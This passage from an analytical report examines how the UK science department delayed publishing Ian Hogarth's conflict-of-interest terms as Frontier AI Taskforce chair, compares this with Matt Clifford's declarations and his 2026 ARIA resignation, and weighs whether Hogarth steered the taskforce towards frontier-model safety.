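Other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Labour had taken office in July 2024 and may have wanted to publish more than its predecessor. Journalists were also pressing for such declarations. Earlier that year, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*, the newsletter's reporting had forced the government to publish the interests of Simon Blagden, a Conservative donor who headed its broadband agency, Building Digital UK.

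DSIT may instead have published because Hogarth had finished his sales, the condition he had mentioned at the hearing. Its note on the February 2025 update refers only to his reappointment, so the sales were probably already in the October version. DSIT kept roughly to the timetable he had described if the last sale went through that autumn, but waited months longer than it needed to if he had finished by early 2024. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the department has not published the dates of the sales. The timing still suggests that the request about Clifford prompted publication, because a department waiting only for Hogarth's sales had no reason to publish within days of somebody else's register.

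Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, 11 days after the register appeared. Parliament's list gives no subject for the letter and shows no published reply.

### The case for waiting

Publishing the name of a company while a shareholder is trying to sell can harm both the seller and the company. A buyer who knows that the owner has to sell can hold out for a lower price. Other investors may wonder why the government's AI chair is selling, even if they know the official reason, and that could hurt a small company trying to raise money. If the price leaks, they may also treat it as a sign of what the company is worth. Conjecture and Lakera were young enough for these risks to matter.

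The argument is weaker for Anthropic. Hogarth had already disclosed in the *Financial Times* that he owned some of the company, and the press release had made public that he would sell his holdings in companies building foundation models, so any buyer could work out that he would be selling his Anthropic shares. If the fixed price applied from the beginning, it also reduced the risk to Hogarth himself, because he would not receive more than the June 2023 value however well he bargained, and the shares were soon worth much more than that.

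Commercial sensitivity also does not explain why the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) withheld the general terms. None of the terms it eventually disclosed, such as Hogarth's duty of confidence, identifies an investment he was selling, a buyer or a price. DSIT could have published all of them in June 2023, or at the latest in Munby's reply to Stowell, without affecting any sale.

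A better defence of the delay is that Munby's scrutiny, not publication, was meant to be the main check. She could examine Hogarth's finances in full and require him to act, which no newspaper could do. She could also promise him confidentiality, without which he might have declared less or turned the job down. Governments that want experienced people for unpaid work have to leave them some privacy, and the Lords committee accepted that this needed to be balanced against disclosure.

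But an internal review cannot reassure people who cannot see it. In the months after June 2023, the taskforce recruited its first researchers, sought access to the companies' models and prepared for the summit. In April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, Politico reported that the institute still could not test new models extensively before their release, despite the agreements companies had made at Bletchley. Somebody might reasonably have asked whether its chair was pressing Anthropic hard enough. There is no sign that he was not, but the person asking could not have found out whether he still owned part of the company, which DSIT could have disclosed in one sentence.

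The delay is also hard to reconcile with the rules DSIT cited. Its register refers to the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which, as Democracy for Sale quoted it, requires members "as a minimum" to "declare publicly" any interests that may conflict with their duties. The quoted words set no deadline, and DSIT may not have applied the Code to direct appointees in 2023. If it did, this minimum requirement went unmet for 16 months, which is a long time.

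Secrecy may also have hurt Hogarth. The most persuasive fact in his favour was that he had sold his holdings at a price fixed when he took office. He told the Lords that selling had been expensive, but the pricing rule was not public until October 2024. Before then, critics could suppose that he was profiting from the AI boom while advising ministers on AI. Stowell had warned him of this risk when she said that publication would protect him as much as anybody else.

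The committee's compromise would have avoided most of these problems. DSIT had good reason to keep the prices and buyers private, and perhaps the names of the smaller companies until Hogarth had sold his shares in them, but no comparable reason to withhold the terms or to go months without saying whether the sales were complete.

### What DSIT published about Clifford

Clifford's declarations are the closest comparison for Hogarth's. Both men were technology investors who advised DSIT on AI under the same Permanent Secretary, and DSIT published both men's declarations late. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) first appeared on 10 October 2024, when Clifford had been on the institute's advisory board for 11 months. He had also led a review for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Labour government's programme for using AI in the economy and public services, and that appointment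 had ended five weeks before the page appeared.

DSIT published far more detail about Matt Clifford's interests than about Hogarth's. Its reply to the Freedom of Information request included Clifford's appointment letter for the review, with the conditions on his interests, and removed only some personal information. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the conditions for his next post, as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. These cover several points that the summary of Hogarth's agreement omits.

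| Detail | Hogarth | Clifford |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings outside the role's scope | Faculty named, otherwise only companies where he was a director | 40 direct shareholdings named, whether in scope or not |
| Meaning of "in scope" | Not defined | Five kinds of business, including training AI models and building safety tools |
| Stakes in other people's funds | Passive minority stakes exempt, with no limit given | No changes to a passive stake worth over about £2,500 in any one company |
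| How to value shares for sale | June 2023 price, method not given | Latest valuation, or a price settled with the company if that was over a year old |
| Time allowed for selling | Not given | Six months for Faculty, followed by a review |

These conditions date from January 2025, and DSIT may have learned from Hogarth's case when it wrote them. They also applied to a broader job, since an adviser on AI opportunities could affect almost any technology company. Even so, they show a department can publish this kind of agreement nearly in full. DSIT withheld the value of individual shareholdings as personal data, so the sizes of Hogarth's stakes would probably have stayed private. But it could have released his agreement with the figures and names blacked out.

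Clifford's longer list also shows financial links with Hogarth that Hogarth's own register does not. Clifford had invested in a private fund called "Plural Platform", apparently a fund of Hogarth's firm. He also owned shares in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired, and in Helsing, which Hogarth had named as one of his own investments. So Clifford, the vice-chair of the advisory board, stood to gain if the chair's firm did well. The sums may have been small, and neither the fund nor the companies were central to the institute's work. But when Stowell's committee asked about conflicts of interest in 2023, nobody could have learned of these links from the public record.

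Even this register was incomplete. In January 2025 Democracy for Sale reported that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund that invested in AI companies, while he wrote the action plan. He had told DSIT about the role, but the department left it out of the register. When the newsletter asked why, DSIT said he had already left. The fund's website still listed him, and Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down the previous week, just as the newsletter began asking questions. Clifford said the role was unpaid, and that he had attended no board meetings and given no advice on any AI company.

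DSIT had also left out the companies owned through Entrepreneur First, the investment firm Clifford co-founded, apparently because it considered the information commercially sensitive. Within a few months Democracy for Sale obtained the full list through another Freedom of Information request. Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies. At least eight companies it had invested in were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group that lobbied for changes to copyright law that would favour AI developers.

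Munby had also cited commercial sensitivity as the reason for keeping Hogarth's agreement private. The later release of Clifford's list suggests that DSIT applied this reason too readily, though Clifford's investments were not for sale at the time, so the risk of harm was lower. The Hakluyt episode is more revealing, because DSIT had every incentive to get the facts right and still did not have an up-to-date account of an adviser's outside role. Journalists noticed because they could compare a website with the register DSIT had published. Nobody could have checked Hogarth's interests in this way before October 2024.

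Few readers of a long list can tell which of several hundred start-ups a government AI policy would affect, and one serious conflict is easy to miss among many trivial ones. Hogarth's register is shorter and vaguer, but it shows which four companies mattered most. The most useful register would include both a full list and the department's judgement of what was in scope.

### Clifford's resignation from ARIA

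The second comparison is Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 as its managing director for international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America and planned to remain chair of ARIA. On 2 September, Figueiredo (2026) reported Anthropic's defence in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. The company said that Clifford would recuse himself and that ARIA's executives would continue to decide procurement and programme spending.

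Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and said she would publish the answer. On 7 September Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. He presented this as his own decision, but *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web. Times Higher Education reported that he agreed to stay until 6 November, at the request of the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, so that the government could look for a successor. He kept both jobs until then, under safeguards much like those that MPs had just rejected.

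Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Reynolds the day Clifford resigned. In the letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked when Clifford had told the department about the job and which criteria officials had used to approve it. He also asked the government to publish its assessment, its advice and the safeguards. Stowell had asked more gently for much the same information about Hogarth three years earlier, and had been offered a private meeting.

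In both cases officials reviewed the conflict in private and judged that they could manage it. Clifford's arrangement ended five days after MPs learned of it, which suggests that an internal review can miss how a conflict will look to others. This supports earlier disclosure, because if MPs object at the start, the government can still change the terms or choose someone else. By October 2024, an objection to Hogarth's terms would have come too late to affect his first year.

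Hogarth would not necessarily have had to resign if DSIT had published his terms in 2023. His stake in Anthropic was already public when ministers appointed him, and no committee demanded that he step down. If MPs had read the agreement, they would have learned that he was selling at a fixed price, which would probably have reassured most of them, though they might have asked harder questions about Plural.

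The two conflicts also differed in kind. Clifford was taking on a new interest while in public office, as a senior employee who would owe his employer loyalty and continuing work. Hogarth already owned his shares when ministers approached him, and once he had sold them Anthropic had no further claim on him. While he was still selling, however, his position was in one respect more delicate than Clifford's, because his taskforce was meant to test Anthropic's models, whereas ARIA only bought a licence from the company.

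Clifford's new job could not have stayed secret for long, because a company that hires someone to deal with governments has to tell those governments. But a small shareholding in a private company can go unnoticed for years unless the owner or the department discloses it. Hogarth had mentioned two of his shareholdings in a newspaper, but only DSIT could tell the public which of the others mattered and whether he still owned them.

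## Whether the choice shaped what the taskforce worked on

The taskforce Hogarth described in September 2023 differed slightly from the one ministers had announced in April. If he caused the change, that would support the suspicion that his appointment tilted the taskforce towards catastrophic risks, or towards the large laboratories that build frontier AI. But ministers had changed their minds in the meantime, and the public record would look much the same whether he or they caused the change.

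### From adoption to safety testing

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out the first brief on 24 April. Ministers expected the taskforce to build sovereign capability, improve public services and help direct about £900 million of spending on computing power. Safety was already part of the plan. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, called the safety and reliability of AI the greatest capability Britain could develop, and said the taskforce would prioritise it. Her reason was that people and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. She did not mention AI escaping human control, the fear behind Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay.

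The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described a narrower mission in its first progress report, on 7 September. Hogarth, who wrote the report in the first person, said the Prime Minister had asked for a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced models. His two examples were AI that helps people carry out cyber-attacks and AI that makes biological threats worse. He did not mention sovereign capability or trials in public services.

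By February 2024, when Hogarth published his third progress report, the aims from April had fared very differently:

| Aim in April 2023 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Safe and reliable models | Became the main work, with an emphasis on dangerous capabilities |
| Sovereign capability | Hogarth was to advise on whether to build a British language model, with no deadline |
| Trials in public services within six months | Absent from all three of his progress reports |
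| Computing power | The taskforce helped to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol |

Ministers had not formally dropped any of these aims. In a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, the Technology Secretary still expected the taskforce to strengthen British AI capability and deliver public-sector uses for frontier models. Hogarth had left both out of his progress report 12 days earlier. The omission is some of the best evidence that he had his own priorities, though a progress report tends to focus on work already done, and his team had so far mostly hired people.

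Cost may explain the fate of sovereign capability better than Hogarth's convictions do, since any chair would have faced it. When Baroness Stowell asked him at the Lords hearing whether there would ever be a British sovereign language model, he replied that a leading model cost about $100 million to train. That was roughly £80 million, or four-fifths of the taskforce's initial budget, for a model that would soon be out of date. He suggested that adapting an older open model might be a better use of public money.

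The work on public services seems to have moved elsewhere. In December 2023, Donelan told MPs that the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had set up a separate unit to look at using AI across public services (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Hogarth may have been glad to lose the task, but he lacked the authority to give it to another department.

### Why national security came first

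At the Lords hearing on 12 September, Baroness Harding pressed Hogarth harder on his priorities than anyone else. She had run NHS Test and Trace during the pandemic and told him she had been in a similar position. She noted that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Mary Warnock, whose report had led to Britain's law on fertility treatment, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding asked whether the taskforce would protect vulnerable people in everyday life or deal only with national security.

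Hogarth asked for patience because he was 11 weeks into the job and would announce more board members. He pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, as someone with a different point of view. She could tell the board about patients who had already diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT before seeing her. That knowledge is useful, but it did not address Harding's point about ethics or civil society.

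She then asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities. "Not at all", Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee, calling it "a sequencing challenge". He said people in the frontier AI community had begun to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ignoring them could do great harm. The taskforce could turn to the opportunities once it had addressed those dangers. He had learned from building start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing, and the summit was seven weeks away.

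This is a reasonable way to run a small team with a deadline. But the warnings Hogarth cited came from people who built or studied frontier models, so their shared assumptions could have shaped the agenda. Harding similarly said he seemed to be assembling a taskforce from a single discipline. Hogarth answered that he was bringing in national security experts, and his board did include the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. They had their own sources and could have told him if the AI researchers were exaggerating. But they broadened the board's expertise more than the range of harms it was likely to consider.

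The way Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress may have had a subtler effect. He counted its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 50 in September 2023 to 150 in October and 168 in January 2024. Someone who had spent 20 years studying discrimination in the benefits system would have added nothing to that total, so a chair who reports such a figure to ministers every few months has a reason to hire another machine-learning specialist instead.

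Later progress reports provide evidence on whether "sequencing" was a plan or an excuse. In its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed societal harm among four areas of risk that it would demonstrate at the summit, alongside misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), again included societal impacts among four areas for testing, and he had recruited a research director to lead that work. The other areas were misuse, the safeguards built into models, and autonomous systems. The work on autonomous systems came closest to the fears in his essay, because it covered whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful AI.

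The work on society followed within months, as he had promised, but work on the opportunities did not. On 28 November, 11 weeks after Harding raised the subject of ethics, the Bishop of Leeds asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, whether the new institute had any ethicists. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Committee that he did not know. An official, Sam Cannicott, said the institute would need to involve ethicists when it studied manipulation and trust.

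### Neil Lawrence's question about the Ministry of Defence

Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who gave evidence alongside Hogarth, accepted that security was a serious subject but was "curious" why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. He described the American equivalent as purely a defence taskforce under the Deputy Secretary of Defense. He said he would also have worked closely with Canada, which had deep expertise in AI, because the United States could ignore Britain or Canada on its own.

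Lawrence had chaired a group that collected ideas for the taskforce on DSIT's behalf. None of the ideas concerned defence, and one involved working closely with the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government. He did not say when the group met, but its ideas fitted the April brief much better than the September one, so the change of direction probably left some of DSIT's preparation unused.

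Moving the work to the Ministry of Defence would not have satisfied Harding, since a defence ministry would have been even less likely to study bias or online harm. Lawrence's question still suggests that "national security first" was not the obvious agenda for a science department. Someone had to choose it, and Hogarth told the peers that "we have chosen" it, without saying whether "we" included ministers.

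Lawrence also thought that people were paying too much attention to the taskforce. He had advised the government for seven years and was "a little annoyed" to hear that it lacked expertise. He compared the taskforce's £100 million with the budget of roughly £7 billion a year at UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. Even if Hogarth did influence what the taskforce worked on, it accounted for a small part of government spending on science.

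### What ministers had already decided

Before the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of three AI companies, announced the safety summit and obtained the companies' promise of access to their models. In the announcement itself, ministers made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. Hogarth could have shaped these decisions only if he was already advising ministers in private, and there is no sign that he was. The outside adviser they named in April was Matt Clifford.

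The dates also fit other explanations. Hogarth's essay appeared before Sunak took up the subject and may have helped to persuade him, but Hogarth would have had that influence as a writer even if somebody else had become chair. Ministers may also have chosen him because he agreed with what they had just decided. In that case his appointment resulted from the new agenda, though he could still have pushed it further than they intended.

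The order of events after June is also weak evidence that Hogarth shaped the work, because the prime minister had called a safety summit for November and would have wanted any chair to prepare for it. Stronger evidence would be a record of Hogarth persuading officials to delay trials they had proposed in public services, or a rival candidate's plans to start with different work. No such document appears to be public.

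Hogarth's formal position limited what he could do alone. He reported to ministers, and DSIT's Permanent Secretary was answerable for the money. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that Sunak and Donelan "took the call" to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute. The decision required ministers because it committed public money for years, so he was doing more than giving them the credit that chairs usually give.

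In November 2023, Stowell suggested to Camrose that policy had shifted towards safety once the taskforce existed. Camrose, answering for the government, acknowledged the change of emphasis. He said the March white paper on AI regulation had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, in tone if not in substance. Since then, he said, so much effort had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit that much of what the government said was bound to be about safety. By his account, the taskforce helped change how ministers talked about AI, but he did not attribute the change to its chair.

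In February 2025 the agenda changed again while the chair stayed the same. The Labour government, which had kept Hogarth on, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform* that the institute would no longer monitor risks to society and no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control. Meyer was judging by the government's announcement, which is weak evidence of what the researchers went on to do. Still, if Hogarth had been running the institute according to his essay, he is unlikely to have chosen to play down the danger the essay was about.

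Hogarth's claim that the focus had been on security from the start fits what he told the Lords in September 2023, but not his February 2024 list of testing areas, which included AI's effects on society. Ministers of both parties seem to have decided what the institute was for, and Hogarth seems to have adapted his account of its purpose to each party's decision.

### Large laboratories and open models

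The second suspicion is that Hogarth favoured the few companies at the frontier. Ben Brooks of Stability AI came close to saying this at the Lords hearing, where he complained that the government was neglecting open models. He argued that most businesses would never need a model like DeepMind's and would do better with small ones that they could inspect, adapt and run without sending their data abroad. He feared that AI would become as concentrated as the internet, with its one dominant search engine and three cloud providers, and he wanted ministers to make competition and open innovation an explicit aim.

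Hogarth did not side with the large laboratories in his reply. He said that developers of closed models kept their training data secret and that their lead tended to grow, because the best model attracts customers whose money pays for the next one. He added that he had "real scar tissue around monopolies" from suing Ticketmaster when he ran his start-up. But he did not think open models would solve these problems. He said that companies such as Meta and Stability AI released them for business reasons, and that nobody could recall a model after its release. Criminals had already adapted some open image generators to make child sexual abuse material.

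Hogarth owned part of Stability AI, whose main product was an open image generator. He raised the subject in front of a parliamentary committee, which a chair who wanted to protect that investment would not have done.

At the same hearing, Lawrence warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", referring to big technology companies that wanted to keep AI closed so that nobody could disrupt them. He did not accuse the taskforce, but it could still have helped those companies if its research had led to rules that only the richest developers could afford to follow.

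Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, raised this possibility with Donelan in December 2023. She said people had brought the same worry to her early on, and denied that the government was "pulling up the drawbridge" behind the leading companies. The summit had included firms with as few as five employees. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to Stowell, Donelan had also promised that the new institute would examine open-source systems and would not decide regulation. The second promise matters more, because a body that cannot make rules has limited power to help the companies it studies.

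By concentrating on frontier models, the taskforce gave the large laboratories more scrutiny than anyone else, but it also gave them free testing and a close relationship with the officials who understood their products best. The companies evidently valued this, since nine of them agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test new models before and after release.

### Decisions involving companies he had owned

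No recorded decision clearly favoured a company because Hogarth had invested in it. The nearest case is Faculty, which the taskforce named as one of its 11 partner organisations in October 2023. Hogarth had owned shares in Faculty and later sold them, but the date of the sale is not public. He was still selling some of his investments in mid-September, so he may have been a shareholder when the partnership began.

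An innocent explanation is that Faculty was on good terms with the government before Hogarth arrived. Ministers had quoted its chief executive, Marc Warner, in their April announcement. It is also unclear whether the taskforce paid Faculty. DSIT's register shows no procurements to declare, which would fit either an unpaid partnership or a contract agreed after Hogarth had sold his stake.

The rule that fixed Hogarth's sale prices at their June 2023 level may not have covered Faculty. Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, disclosed the rule to MPs in December 2023, ten months before DSIT published the register, and said he could not profit from anything he did with the taskforce. But she described the rule as covering holdings within the taskforce's scope, and DSIT had placed Faculty outside that scope. DSIT could remove the doubt by publishing the date of the sale and the terms of the partnership.

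The other companies gained little that anyone can trace to him. Anthropic had promised access to its models before his appointment was public. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, the government agreed to explore using Anthropic's Claude in public services. The deal was not exclusive, and Hogarth had sold his shares by about then. Conjecture had asked for a body that could halt the training of dangerous models, and did not get one. Neither Conjecture nor Lakera was among the 11 partners.

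Favouritism could also have taken forms that leave no public trace. When Hogarth announced in February 2024 that the institute had begun testing unreleased models, he wrote only that they came from "leading AI companies". An outsider could not tell whether the institute tested Anthropic's models first or last, or whether the testers had softened a result.

### What the Lords committee concluded

*Large language models and generative AI*, a February 2024 report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, contains the fullest official assessment of the change in priorities. The committee supported the government's general approach but thought it had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow view of AI safety. It called fears for humanity's survival exaggerated and wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and near-term risks.

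The peers' criticism applied only partly to Hogarth's choices. He had put cyber-attacks first, and these were also among the immediate dangers on which the peers wanted faster action. They defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and thought one unlikely within three years but did not rule one out. They considered it naive to rely on companies' voluntary promises and asked for compulsory tests of the riskiest models, which was further than the government that had appointed him wanted to go.

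The peers described two routes to capture. Companies might lobby officials directly, or officials who lacked technical knowledge might come to depend on a few private experts. The peers also warned of groupthink, in which one view dominates because nobody systematically challenges it, and cited the official lessons from the Iraq war. They had heard concerns that people who worried about catastrophe, often the developers of the models, were dominating the debate. Some witnesses who warned of capture had interests of their own. For instance, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which feared a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, invests in AI.

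The peers concluded that the risk of capture was "real and growing". They recommended that officials appoint people to challenge policies internally, measure how new standards affect competition, and consult publicly on proposed technical standards. In a passage on conflicts of interest, they said there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments and the change of policy. They did not examine whether he and the people around him thought too much alike.

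The government came closest to a full answer in April 2024, seven months after Harding's question, in the response that Donelan sent to Stowell. On capture, it offered only its procedure for staff conflicts of interest and did not take up the idea of built-in challenge. On the charge of narrowness, ministers pointed to their wider spending, including £1.5 billion on computing power, compared with £100 million for the institute. They agreed that the institute needed diverse skills and promised to appoint more people who studied AI's effects on society. For ethics, the institute worked with experts in a neighbouring DSIT unit.

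When Stowell objected, Donelan (2024) maintained in a letter dated 16 May that the government's strategy was balanced. Six days later, Sunak called a general election, which his party lost.
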